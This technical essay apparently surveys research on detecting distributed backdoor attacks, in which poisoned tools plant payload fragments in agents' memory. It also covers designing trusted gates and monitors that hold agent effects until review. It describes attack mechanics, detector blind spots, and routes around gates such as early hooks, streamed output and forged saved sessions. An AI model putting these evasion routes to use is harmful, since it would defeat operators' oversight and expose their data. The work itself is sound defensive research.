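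A central log can therefore contain evidence that no single agent's record does. If there were ten independent pairs of bits instead of one, all ten would match in every attack but in only one in 1,024 benign runs. The distance would then rise to about 0.999.

What the log doesn't record also limits a detector. If two companies have the same poisoned tools and the same tasks, but only one has the assembler on its post-run machine, their logs have identical distributions. No detector that reads only the log can tell at which company the payload will run.

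In practice, nobody knows *A* exactly, because the attacker can change it. The bound can rule out a view that cannot work, but a large distance does not guarantee that anyone will build a good detector.

### Noticing an insertion without understanding it

A detector can flag an insertion without identifying what it does. If a block of unreadable text follows the salary table, a reviewer can see that it does not belong there. To find out what the program does, the reviewer would need all four fragments, their order and the key. During the run, some fragments may not have arrived yet. After the run, an investigator with the complete log might rebuild the program, provided the log includes the task text that supplies the key.

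Fernandez Arias and colleagues make the same distinction. In their main tests, one observation was often enough to notice that a payload was being planted, although no single observation contained the payload. They describe this as a smaller claim than detecting the whole attack. Noticing the insertion is also easier to act on, since an operator can stop the run and find out later what was inserted.

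Tools also add harmless material to their output, such as a digital signature or a compressed image. A detector that flags this material has correctly detected an addition but raised a false alarm about an attack, so its usefulness depends on how often ordinary tools make such additions.

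## How early can an attack be flagged, and how often is the alarm false?

An alarm about added text is useful only if it comes before the run ends and doesn't keep interrupting ordinary work. Fernandez Arias and colleagues measured both in their study of the distributed backdoor. They gave each of five models 100 tasks with the database tools and 100 with the weather, news and geography tools, once with clean tools and once with some tools poisoned. These runs and some extra ones from the data collection make up the 2,082 runs, which averaged 14 steps. They also generated 300 runs on new tasks only for testing.

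### Which runs count as safe

Because the study labels a run unsafe only if the payload executed, the safe runs include many with poisoned tools.

| What happened | Runs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No fragment entered the run | 1,101 | Safe |
| Fragments entered, but the payload never ran | 553 | Safe |
| The payload ran | 428 | Unsafe |

If only three of the four fragments arrive during the salary query, the run counts as safe. If a detector flags such a run, the study counts it as a false alarm, even though the company would want to know that three of its tools were poisoned.

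Accuracy is a poor measure here because 79.4% of runs are safe, so a program that called every run safe would be right that often.

Fernandez Arias and colleagues measure the timing of each alarm relative to events that the detectors never see: the arrival of each fragment during the run, then assembly and execution after the last step. No field in the log indicates whether the tools were poisoned.

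### The detectors

The study compares six kinds of detector.

| Detector | What it learned from | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two general language models | No training for this job | The text of the run |
| AgentDoG, a safety model for agents | Other agent runs, labelled safe or unsafe | The text of the run |
| Anomaly detectors | Clean runs only | Statistics of the run |
| Feature classifiers | Labelled runs from the study | Statistics of the run so far |
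| Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | Labelled runs from the study | The text of the run |
| Per-observation detector | Labelled runs from the study | Statistics of the current observation |

The main results come from a feature classifier that uses gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs are simple measurements of the text. One is Shannon entropy, which is high when a text uses many different characters about equally often:

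H = −Σ *p*ᶜ log₂ *p*ᶜ,

where *p*ᶜ is the share of the text made up of character *c*. A text that uses two characters equally often has an entropy of 1 bit per character, and one that uses eight equally often has 3 bits. Encrypted text scores higher than a table of names and salaries.

To avoid testing a detector on runs it had learned from, the researchers split the 2,082 runs into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

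### Training on complete runs or on prefixes

After each step, a prefix detector calculates the probability that the run is unsafe, using only the steps so far. If *p*(*N*) is the probability after *N* steps and τ is the alarm threshold, the first alarm comes at step

*N*\* = min {*N* : *p*(*N*) > τ}.

If the probabilities at steps 1 to 4 were 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 would trigger an alarm at step 3, and a threshold of 0.75 would trigger one at step 4.

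Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained this detector in two ways. The full-run-trained version learned from complete runs, because nobody knows the correct label until a run has finished, but it had to score unfinished runs. Every complete unsafe run contains all four fragments, so a complete run with only one is always safe. This version may therefore have learned to treat a single fragment as a sign of a failed attack, which would explain why it raises the alarm late.

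The prefix-trained version learned from partial runs of every length, each given the label of the completed run, so an opening step with one fragment could count as an example of an unsafe run. The researchers set this version's threshold as low as possible while keeping false alarms to at most 1% of the training runs that contained no fragments.

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Median step of first alarm | Median steps left | False alarms, no fragments | False alarms, all safe runs |
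|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-trained | 99.5% | 1 | 12 | 1.1% | 27.6% |
| Full-run-trained, τ = 0.5 | 99.1% | 8 | 5 | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Full-run-trained, τ = 0.75 | 94.9% | 9 | 4 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Full-run-trained, τ = 0.9 | 86.0% | 11 | 3 | 0.2% | 2.5% |

The prefix-trained detector missed two of the 428 successful attacks and typically left twelve steps to stop the run. Alarms before the first fragment made up only 0.9% of the prefix-trained detector's detections and 0.5% of the full-run-trained detector's at a threshold of 0.5. The log contains no sign of the attack until a fragment arrives, so an earlier alarm can be right only by chance.

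The long warning depends on how early the attack starts. Since the median first alarm comes at step 1 and hardly any alarms precede a fragment, in roughly half the attacks or more a poisoned tool must have delivered its first fragment in the opening step. The warning would be shorter if agents spent ten steps planning before calling a tool. The study also measures the warning in steps rather than seconds, and several sub-agents working at once can get through twelve steps quickly. Whether the warning prevents anything depends on how the trusted gate responds to the alarm.

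### Why the false-alarm rate is both 1.1% and 27.6%

The two rates describe the same alarms with different denominators. The prefix-trained detector flagged about 12 of the 1,101 runs without fragments (1.1%) and about 444 of the 553 runs in which fragments arrived but the payload never ran (80%). Together, that makes about 456 alarms on 1,654 safe runs, or 27.6%. The study gives only the two overall rates, and the other numbers are calculated from them.

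A detector that reacts to the first fragment will almost inevitably have a high false-alarm rate by this measure, because whether the attack succeeds depends on tool calls the agents have not yet made. Even a detector that flagged every run with a fragment and no others would have a false-alarm rate of 553 in 1,654, or 33.4%.

Counting every run with a fragment as an attack makes more sense for an operator who wants to find poisoned tools. By that standard, the prefix-trained detector caught about 870 of 981 attacked runs (89%) and raised false alarms on 1.1% of clean runs. The 27.6% figure matters more to an operator who wants to interrupt only runs that would have ended in harm, but there seems to be little reason to let a run with a poisoned tool continue.

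### Ten attacks in 10,000 runs

A false-alarm rate of 1.1% sounds low, but attacks may be rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs in a month, of which 10 are successful attacks, and no other run contains a fragment. The prefix-trained detector would flag

10 × 0.995 ≈ 10 attacks

and

9,990 × 0.011 ≈ 110 clean runs.

Only about one alarm in twelve would be real. In general, if a share π of runs are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

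π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR is the share of attacks flagged and FPR is the share of clean runs flagged. At π = 0.001 this gives 8.3%. If attacks were ten times as common, it would be about 48%, with the same detector and almost the same number of false alarms.

If each alarm takes ten minutes to review (an invented figure), reviewing them takes the company 20 hours a month and finds ten attacks. That could be well worth it for a system that handles salaries, but much less so for one that summarises the weather. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector trained on full runs would raise about 40 false alarms instead of 110, but it would typically give five steps of warning instead of twelve.

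The estimate of 110 is uncertain because it rests on about 12 false alarms. If the company's runs resembled the study's and were independent of each other, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.9%, or 56 to 190 false alarms. A real company's runs would also differ from the study's, especially if its legitimate tools often return long or unusual text.

The example also leaves out poisoned runs in which the attack fails. At the study's success rate, ten successful attacks would come with about 13 failed ones, and the detector would flag about 10 of the failed ones. These extra alarms would help the company, since each one points to a poisoned tool.

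### One observation is often enough

Fernandez Arias and colleagues found that all four detectors they compared typically flagged the distributed backdoor in the first or second step of a run, even though the attack spreads its payload over several agents. They tested the prefix detector and the per-observation detector, each with and without the length of the observation as an input, and set thresholds to give about 1% false alarms on runs without fragments. The per-observation detector flagged 100% of successful attacks with the length and 93.7% without it. The prefix detector flagged 99.3% with the length and 99.5% without it.

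Earlier steps add so little because the fragment stands out from the genuine result beside it, regardless of what the other sub-agents have received. The 99.5% detection rate is therefore not evidence that the prefix detector identifies how the fragments fit together. An operator whose tools return predictable text might get most of the benefit by checking each observation on its own as it arrives.

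Early warning depends on the fragments being conspicuous. Fernandez Arias and colleagues retrained the detectors on altered logs in which the fragments stood out less. When either length or entropy remained as a cue, the detector trained on full runs gave about as much warning as before. With neither cue, it still flagged nearly every successful attack before the run ended, but several steps later and usually after the last fragment had arrived. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, both the prefix detector and the per-observation detector missed many attacks.

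When length was unavailable, earlier steps helped with some tools but not others. The prefix detector did better for all five models with the database tools, but worse for four of the five with the weather, news and geography tools. Reading more of the log may still not be enough. Hu and Wang found that even monitors with the full record missed distributed attacks unless they could recover a version of the text that showed the payload.

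The altered logs came from recorded runs, so the agents never read the less conspicuous fragments. Agents might respond differently to those fragments, which could change how often the attack succeeds and how often a detector catches it.

### Why general safety detectors fail

Fernandez Arias and colleagues tried three ready-made detectors, which a company might prefer to one trained on a particular attack. None of them could tell successful attacks from safe runs. The middle column below is calculated from the precision and recall in their paper.

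| Detector | Attacks flagged | Safe runs flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2% | about 5% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.3% | about 64% | 40.3% |
| AgentDoG | 93.2% | about 91% | 25.9% |

Both general language models flagged safe runs more often than attacks. AgentDoG caught most attacks, but only because it flagged 91.8% of all runs. These are small models, and the study did not try a frontier model as a judge.

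AgentDoG does much better on the kind of danger its developers designed it to detect. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports 87.4% to 92.8% accuracy for the model's three versions on ATBench, a set of 500 agent runs. Half of those runs are unsafe, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. ATBench counts a run as unsafe if the agent visibly does something unsafe at any point. The unsafe runs in AgentDoG's training data also had to show the agent acting unsafely, for example by obeying an injected instruction or misusing a tool.

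In a distributed backdoor, the agents do none of this, so a detector of bad behaviour has nothing to find. This explains why AgentDoG could not separate the two groups, but not why it flagged nine out of ten safe runs, most of which contained no fragment. Perhaps the logs looked too different from its training data, but the study doesn't test this.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a later version, which also judges complete runs for unsafe behaviour. Fernandez Arias and colleagues cite only the original, so their result is not direct evidence about the later version.

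The anomaly detectors, trained only on clean runs, also failed. Fernandez Arias and colleagues think this is because the detectors average their measurements over the whole run, which dilutes a sign that appears in one or two steps.

### When the detector moves to other tools

A trained detector can also fail when the tools change. To measure this, Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained detectors in one environment and tested them in the other. They report two scores, F1 and AUROC, and the same detector can look much better on one than on the other.

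F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a detector flags 80 of 100 attacks and raises 20 false alarms, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. A detector that catches no attacks has an F1 of 0.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as half. It does not depend on a threshold. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

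The table compares gradient boosting, here without any length measurements, with the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B.

| Test | Gradient boosting, F1 | Gradient boosting, AUROC | Qwen3-4B, F1 | Qwen3-4B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both environments mixed | 0.886 | 0.988 | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| New tasks, same environments | 0.891 | 0.983 | 0.849 | 0.988 |
| Trained on weather, news and geography; tested on the database | 0.000 | 0.864 | 0.531 | 0.886 |
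| Trained on the database; tested on weather, news and geography | 0.647 | 0.896 | 0.639 | 0.951 |

New tools made detection worse, while new tasks had little effect. When gradient boosting was applied to the database, its F1 fell from 0.886 to 0.000 because it caught none of the successful attacks. Its AUROC was 0.864, so it still usually scored attacks higher than safe runs.

An invented example shows how F1 can be 0 while AUROC is high. Suppose the detector learned to raise an alarm above 0.5, and in the new environment three attacks score 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15, while three safe runs score 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. No score exceeds 0.5, so the detector raises no alarms and F1 is 0. But the attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of an attack and a safe run, so AUROC is 0.89. A threshold of 0.25 would catch two of the three attacks without a false alarm.

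Setting a new threshold for each environment might work, but the study did not test this, and an AUROC of 0.864 doesn't guarantee it. AUROC averages the detection rate over every possible false-alarm rate, including rates no company would accept, so a detector can rank runs quite well overall and still miss most attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B kept a more useful threshold in the transfer direction where gradient boosting failed completely, but it had no advantage in the other direction. It took 4.76 hours to train on one A100 GPU, while gradient boosting took seconds. Both methods also transferred less well when the fragments stood out less.

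Another weakness of F1 as a guide for operators is that it depends on how common attacks are. About one run in five in this study was a successful attack. If only one in a thousand were, the same detector would raise many more false alarms for each attack it caught, and its F1 would be far lower.

### Detectors that predict failed tasks

Most other detectors that read unfinished runs predict whether the agents will fail at their task. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained one on the final results of past runs. After each step, the detector estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps, called the horizon.

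The alarm was tested on four benchmarks covering web browsing, customer service, agent skills and command-line work. With a target false-alarm rate of 10% on successful runs, it flagged between 56.1% (web browsing) and 93.0% (customer service) of failed runs, averaged over the horizons. On average, the first alarm came with 15% to 39% of the run remaining, counting missed failures as zero.

As with the distributed backdoor, earlier warnings were less reliable. On the customer-service tasks, a horizon of three steps caught 99.7% of failures with 16.5% of the run left. An unlimited horizon gave warning with 55.3% left, but caught only 87.8%. *Divergent Paths* (2026) found a similar trade-off with a system that stops a run once it is confident enough of the outcome. Lowering the required confidence to 80% roughly doubled the computation saved, but about a quarter of the system's early verdicts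 were wrong.

PrefixGuard's way of setting its threshold could also help with a move to new tools. Huang and colleagues take *n* successful runs that they did not use for training, note the highest risk score in each, and sort these from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm target α, they put the threshold just above the score in position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a target of 10%, *k* is 90. If the next successful run comes from the same source as these 99, the chance that it sets off an alarm is at most 10%.

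That is an average over many possible sets of calibration runs, so a particular threshold can do worse. On the customer-service tasks, average false-alarm rates were 10.8% to 13.1%, above the target at every horizon. Every task in the test data also appeared in training, and Huang and colleagues say they have not measured performance on unseen tasks or agents.

An operator could use the same calculation to recalibrate a backdoor detector with clean runs from the new tools. A 1% target would require at least 99 runs, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. The operator would also have to be sure that the runs were clean, because if one of the new tools was already poisoned, many of them would contain fragments and the threshold could be too high to catch the attack.

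*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with about 7 billion parameters that checks a run after every step. It either lets the run continue or raises an alarm and names the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction could have turned failure into success. The researchers built a collection of 2,272 runs, 1,158 safe and 1,114 unsafe. Some of the unsafe runs failed naturally, and language models then voted on which step was decisive. The researchers made the others by inserting an error into a successful run and letting it continue.

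On the test runs, AgentForesight identified the exact step in 59.5% of failures and raised false alarms on 4 of 169 safe runs (2.4%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the general models by these measures, found the exact step almost as often (54.0%) but raised false alarms on 43.2% of safe runs. As in the backdoor study, training for the specific task made a large difference.

The 2.4% false-alarm rate may understate how often false alarms would occur in everyday use. A run counted as safe only if it reached the right answer, had no failed tool calls, and a language model judged every step to be on course. Real agents often recover from a failed call and still succeed, but the test included no such runs. Three of the four false alarms came from mathematics runs in which an agent wrongly rejected a correct answer and then corrected itself, which suggests that false alarms would be more common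 in runs where agents make mistakes but still succeed.

AgentForesight also scored highest on Who&When, an outside collection of failed runs, where it identified the right step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. But the published percentages do not fit the same number of runs for every model. AgentForesight's fit 26 runs or a multiple of 26, while Gemini 3 Flash's fit 43 or a multiple of 43. Each model's score may therefore cover only the runs in which it raised an alarm, which would favour a model that raises fewer alarms. Who&When also contains no successful runs, so it cannot be used to measure a false-alarm rate.

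The studies' results are not directly comparable, because they predict different events and mean different things by "safe".

| Study | What the alarm is about | Runs that count as safe | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez Arias and colleagues | A hidden payload that will run later | Runs whose payload never ran | Flags 99.5% of successful attacks | 1.1% without fragments, 27.6% of all safe runs |
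| Huang and colleagues | A task that will fail | Successful runs | Flags 56.1% to 93.0% of failures | Target of 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues (AgentForesight) | An error that decides the outcome | Successful runs that pass further checks | Finds the exact step in 59.5% of failures | 2.4% |

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) likewise treats PrefixGuard and AgentForesight as predictors of failure. A distributed backdoor does not make the task fail. If the department head gets the correct totals while three sub-agents collect fragments, the run would be labeled a success in PrefixGuard's training data, and even a perfect failure predictor would not flag it. These systems are better suited to detecting a poisoned tool that returns a salary of 16,000 instead of 61,000, because the wrong total makes the run a failure. Even then, the detector would need some sign in the log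 that the salary was false.

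## What must a trusted gate on post-run processing do?

Fernandez Arias and colleagues measured twelve steps of warning, but the result applies only where a trusted layer controls post-run processing and can keep the agents' memory from reaching the assembler. They recorded when the alarms came but did not build or test such a layer, so an operator who wants the benefit has to supply one.

Without that layer, an alarm does not stop the attack. Suppose the detector flags the salary query at step 1 and emails the security team. The agents keep working, the manager returns the totals at step 13, and the reporting software, which contains the assembler, starts a second later. The payload has already run by the time someone opens the email.

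Letting the alarm stop the agents helps only if the alarm fires before the fourth fragment reaches memory, because after that the memory contains the whole payload. If the system also exports memory from aborted runs for debugging, stopping the agents starts the assembler sooner. The gate therefore has to control read access to the memory as well as whether the agents continue.

### Three requirements from 1972

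The standard for such a component comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel worried about a legitimate user who writes a hostile program. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

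Anderson shows how a real computer system, the HIS 635, failed all three requirements. A hardware check kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and the operating system mostly ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Testers had also broken in several times already, so the system was not tamperproof.

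For the salary query, "always invoked" means no program can get the sub-agents' memories except through the gate. Anderson adds that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other two requirements itself. If the nightly backup may copy the memories directly, the backup program becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the operator has to consider the risk from everyone who can restore a backup.

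The gate is hard to tamper-proof because the assembler runs on the operator's own machine. If the gate is a function inside the reporting script, an attacker who controls the script can delete the call to it. The gate needs to run under a separate account, or preferably on a separate machine, and the reporting software must have no permission to change it. The gate's settings need the same protection, because an attacker who raises the alarm threshold to 1.0 could disable the detector without changing any code.

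A program that copies memory, compares hashes and checks a score against a threshold can be short enough to verify. The detector, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with about four billion parameters, is too large to verify or test completely, so it makes sense to keep it outside the gate's core and treat its score as advice. The operator can then make the strong claim that nothing reaches the reporting software without a release, because this depends only on the gate. The claim that no payload reaches the reporting software is weaker, because it also depends on a detector that misses some attacks. Hiring people to attack the gate does not settle either claim because, as Anderson notes, the system's security is still unknown when testers fail to break in.

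Current agents often fall short of these requirements. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They found access checks in individual tools rather than around the whole process, so a file write that the file tool refused succeeded when the agent used the command line. They also argue that rules written into a prompt meet none of Anderson's requirements. Their experiments test whether a boundary holds, not how often attacks work.

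### A gate, step by step

After the manager returns the totals for Alder and Birch, the gate first closes the run by ending every agent process, withdrawing the tools' write permission, and confirming that the processes are gone. It needs to confirm this because an agent can report that a task has stopped while the process keeps running. Li, Huang and colleagues found that this can happen when a task's identifier refers to a wrapper around the process instead of the process itself. A leftover process from a poisoned tool could then add the last fragment after the gate has finished its checks.

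The gate then freezes the memory by copying all three sub-agents' memories to storage that only the gate can write to, and computing a hash of the copy. All later steps use this copy. Otherwise a program could change the memory between the check and the release, and the reporting software would receive unchecked data.

Next, the gate checks that the log is complete enough to rely on. Every observation in the frozen memory needs a log entry with the same text, and the log's last hash must match the copy stored elsewhere. If an observation is in memory but missing from the log, the gate should hold the run because the detector never scored that text.

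The gate must also keep an alarm in force once the detector has raised it. If the threshold is 0.5 and the scores at three successive steps are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, the detector raises an alarm at the second step, but a gate that checks only the final score would miss it.

The gate can now release the run, hold it or discard it. It releases a run that has passed every check. When it holds one, the frozen copy stays where it is while a person or another program investigates. When it discards one, the reporting software receives nothing, but investigators keep the log and an isolated copy of the memory so they can find the poisoned tools.

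Even when the gate approves a release, it does not have to hand over the memory. The report contains two project names and two totals, so the gate can write a new file with only those four values. The new file leaves out any fragment that arrived with the salary table, whether or not the detector noticed it. This does not work for software that saves the agents' memory for later runs, because that software needs much more of the text.

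Anderson sets out permissions in a matrix, with programs in the rows and the things they use in the columns. For this gate, it could look like this:

| Program | Working memory | Central log | Frozen copy | Released file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent | Reads and writes its own, during the run | No access | No access | No access |
| Detector | No access | Reads | No access | No access |
| Gate | Reads, after the run | Reads | Writes once, then reads | Writes |
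| Reporting software | No access | No access | No access | Reads |

### Stopping a run or holding its effects

Computer scientists have worked out what a monitor can enforce if all it can do is stop a program. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that follow a program's steps and end it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor has no information about future steps. It can therefore enforce a policy only if a violation is final, so that nothing the program does later could put it right. If P(τ) means that the sequence of steps τ satisfies the policy, then

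not P(τ) ⇒ not P(τσ) for every continuation σ.

The violation must also show up after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which require that no "bad thing" happens during a run.

Schneider describes such monitors as security automata, which consist of states and permitted moves between them. His example is a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. The "file read" state has no permitted move for sending, so the monitor stops a program that tries to send. A gate can work the same way with the states "closed" and "released". Only a release decision moves it from "closed" to "released", and the "closed" state has no permitted move for reading the memory.

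Two monitors running together enforce both of their policies, so an operator can add a limit on observation length to the gate without redesigning it. But making the gate stricter never violates a policy of this kind, so even a gate that releases nothing satisfies every such policy.

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) judge a monitor by two standards. Soundness requires the monitor's output to obey the policy. Transparency requires the monitor to preserve the meaning of runs that already obey it. They also describe monitors that can do more than stop a program. A suppression automaton can drop a single action and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both.

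An edit automaton can hold effects. It suppresses each action when the program attempts it, and inserts the same action later if the run turns out to be acceptable. Suppose an agent attempts three actions, and only the last one shows whether the run is harmful:

| Attempted action | What a stopping monitor lets out | What a holding gate lets out |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | Action 1 | Nothing |
| Action 2 | Action 2 | Nothing |
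| Action 3, if it shows the run is harmful | Nothing more, but actions 1 and 2 are already out | Nothing |
| Action 3, if it shows the run is harmless | Action 3 | Actions 1, 2 and 3 |

The stopping monitor could have blocked action 1, but then it would have ended the harmless run too.

Whether holding is transparent depends on how strictly one compares the results. Ligatti and colleagues define precise enforcement as letting each valid action out before considering the next, which a holding gate cannot do. Their looser standard, effective enforcement, accepts a different sequence if it has the same meaning. A PDF that arrives two minutes late means the same to the department head, but a sub-agent waiting for the salary table cannot continue without it. Post-run processing is therefore an unusually good place to hold effects, because no agent is waiting for the result.

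### Effects that nobody can take back

The gate must hold any effect that would leave the system, because it cannot recall an email the way it can restore a file from a copy. Even if a second email asks the recipient to ignore the first, the recipient still has the salaries. Engineers who design crash-recovery systems call this the output-commit problem. They solve it by keeping output inside the system until the state that produced it is final.

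Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, apply this rule to language-model agents. Their system, published in October 2026, treats effects differently according to whether it can undo them and whether the agent needs an answer:

| Effect | Example from the salary query | How KAIROS handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a file | Saving the totals in a shared folder | Applies the change to a copy that only the agent can see |
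| Asking another computer to change something | Emailing the totals | Keeps the request back and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| Fetching information | Looking up an exchange rate | Decides before sending the request |
| Replying to the user | Returning the totals | Does not hold it |

The agent continues to work while KAIROS holds an effect. If the agent does something that depends on the held effect, KAIROS holds that as well and settles the whole group together. After a refusal, KAIROS discards the changed files and the unsent requests. But it cannot remove the stand-in reply from the agent's context, so it has to tell the agent that the email never went out.

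### What KAIROS guarantees and what its tests measured

In KAIROS, the agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, and the monitor runs outside it. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent has written all reach the monitor as file operations or network requests. The command line therefore goes through the same check as the file tool, which removes the weakness that Li, Huang and colleagues found in the coding agents.

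Hempel and colleagues give three guarantees, which they call confinement. Every effect that leaves the microVM passes the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold even if the agent is entirely hostile, but they assume that the microVM has no way out except through the monitor, that the host machine and the monitor work correctly, and that the model's supplier does not help the attacker. Hempel and colleagues do not consider escapes from the microVM, covert channels, attacks that only make the system unavailable, or harm caused by the text of the reply alone.

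Confinement ensures that every effect is subject to a decision, but that decision can still be wrong. A written policy releases some effects, refuses others and defers the rest to what Hempel and colleagues call an oracle, which can be a language model or a person. Because the oracle reads untrusted text and may be misled by it, they leave it out of the trusted computing base. It can release an effect that the policy deferred, but never one that the policy refused.

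They tested these decisions on three collections of prompt-injection attacks. Attack success is the share of injection cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Test and agent model | Injection cases | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, KAIROS | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, KAIROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 629 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
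| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 560 | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o mini | 389 | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

AutoDojo is the hardest test of security because its attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds. It still understates the danger, because its attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded, while a real attacker might know the policy and the oracle. The no-defence figures for AgentDyn and AutoDojo come from the benchmarks' own publications, and Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

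When KAIROS was made to refuse everything that the policy would have deferred, attack success on AgentDojo stayed about the same, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. The policy therefore provided most of the security, and deferral and the oracle kept the agent useful. Holding effects also lowers completion rates on longer jobs. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, agents under attack completed 37.1% with KAIROS and 55.5% without a defence. Tasks that continued past one held effect were completed at 90% of their usual rate, and those that continued past two or more at 62%.

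The boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request. These delays are trivial compared with the time a language model takes to respond, but they exclude the time the oracle takes to decide.

The attack-success figures measure how well the policy and the oracle decided, not the microVM's confinement. The benchmarks simulate their tools inside one program, so the researchers replaced the microVM boundary with an adapter that passed each simulated tool call to the monitor. They tested the real boundary only for delay, so the confinement guarantees depend on the design and its assumptions.

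None of the tests included a payload that another program assembles after the run, and KAIROS as described might let one through. Its policy checks the values that determine where an effect goes, such as an email's address or a file's location, but does not require all the text in the email or file to come from a trusted source. A sub-agent could therefore get permission to save its memory in the usual folder even if that memory contains a fragment of the payload. If the reporting software that assembles the fragments runs outside the microVM, the monitor cannot control what it does. An operator could run the reporting software behind the same kind of boundary, so that the payload's file operations and requests would also have to pass a monitor.

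Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, shows that enforcing a permission is different from judging its use. Leong built a monitor that checks signatures on the records an agent receives and limits which files the agent may delete. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. In the other 600 trials, the agent made 83 attempts to delete files outside its permitted area, and none succeeded. Of these attempts, 34 used symbolic links (file names that point to another location) and would have passed a check that looked only at the text of the path. But when a program acting for the attacker held a valid permission, it got files inside the permitted area deleted in 31 of 42 trials. Leong describes the trials as a check that fixed rules work as written, not as an estimate of how well the monitor would resist an attacker who adapts. Like Leong's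 monitor, the salary gate cannot judge how a permission is used. It can ensure that the report contains only a total for Alder and a total for Birch, but it cannot detect that 68,000 should have been 113,000.

### Ways around the gate

Some frameworks let developers attach code, known as a hook, that runs when a particular event occurs. If a hook exports memory whenever a sub-agent finishes, post-run processing in effect begins before the run is over. For example, the Projects sub-agent may finish while the Salaries sub-agent is still waiting for its table. An assembler with access to these exports can execute the payload as soon as the fourth fragment arrives, so it can only be stopped before then.

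When Fernandez Arias and colleagues removed both length and entropy as cues, the detector trained on complete runs flagged only 22.3% of successful attacks before the last fragment arrived. With an early hook, more than three quarters of those attacks would have succeeded before or without an alarm. The gate therefore has to take control of the sub-agents' memories from the start of the run, even though it decides at the end.

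Streamed output causes a similar problem. Many assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it, so an image link in the answer can send data out before the gate has scored anything. KAIROS would not prevent this because it does not hold replies to the user. One compromise is to stream the answer as plain text in a window that loads nothing, and hold the formatted page and the PDF until the gate releases them.

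A gate at the end of the run also cannot undo what a tool has already done. If the wrapper of the Salaries tool copies the pay table to another computer at step 2, discarding the memory at step 13 does not undo the copying. Preventing the copy requires a checkpoint around the tool during the run. Even a checkpoint does not help when the tool runs on its supplier's server, because the supplier receives every request in normal operation.

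The easiest mistake may be to leave a second path to the memory. The central log contains every observation, including any fragments, so guarding the memory achieves nothing if the reporting software can read the log. Backups, crash reports and the files from which an agent resumes an interrupted session may contain the same text. All three coding agents that Li, Huang and colleagues tested loaded a forged record from a saved session as if the user had written it, so someone who can edit the saved session could give those agents new instructions while bypassing the gate.

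### When the detector gives no answer

The detector will eventually crash or take too long, and the gate must then either release the run (fail open) or withhold it (fail closed). KAIROS fails closed, treating a failed call to the oracle or an unreadable answer as a refusal.

Suppose the detector at the company with 10,000 runs a month and 10 successful attacks times out on 200 runs (an invented figure). Each held run takes ten minutes to review.

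| Cause of the time-outs | Failing open | Failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Releases one attack every five months, on average | About 33 hours of review a month |
| The attacker, in every attacked run | Releases all 10 attacks each month | About 33 hours of review a month |

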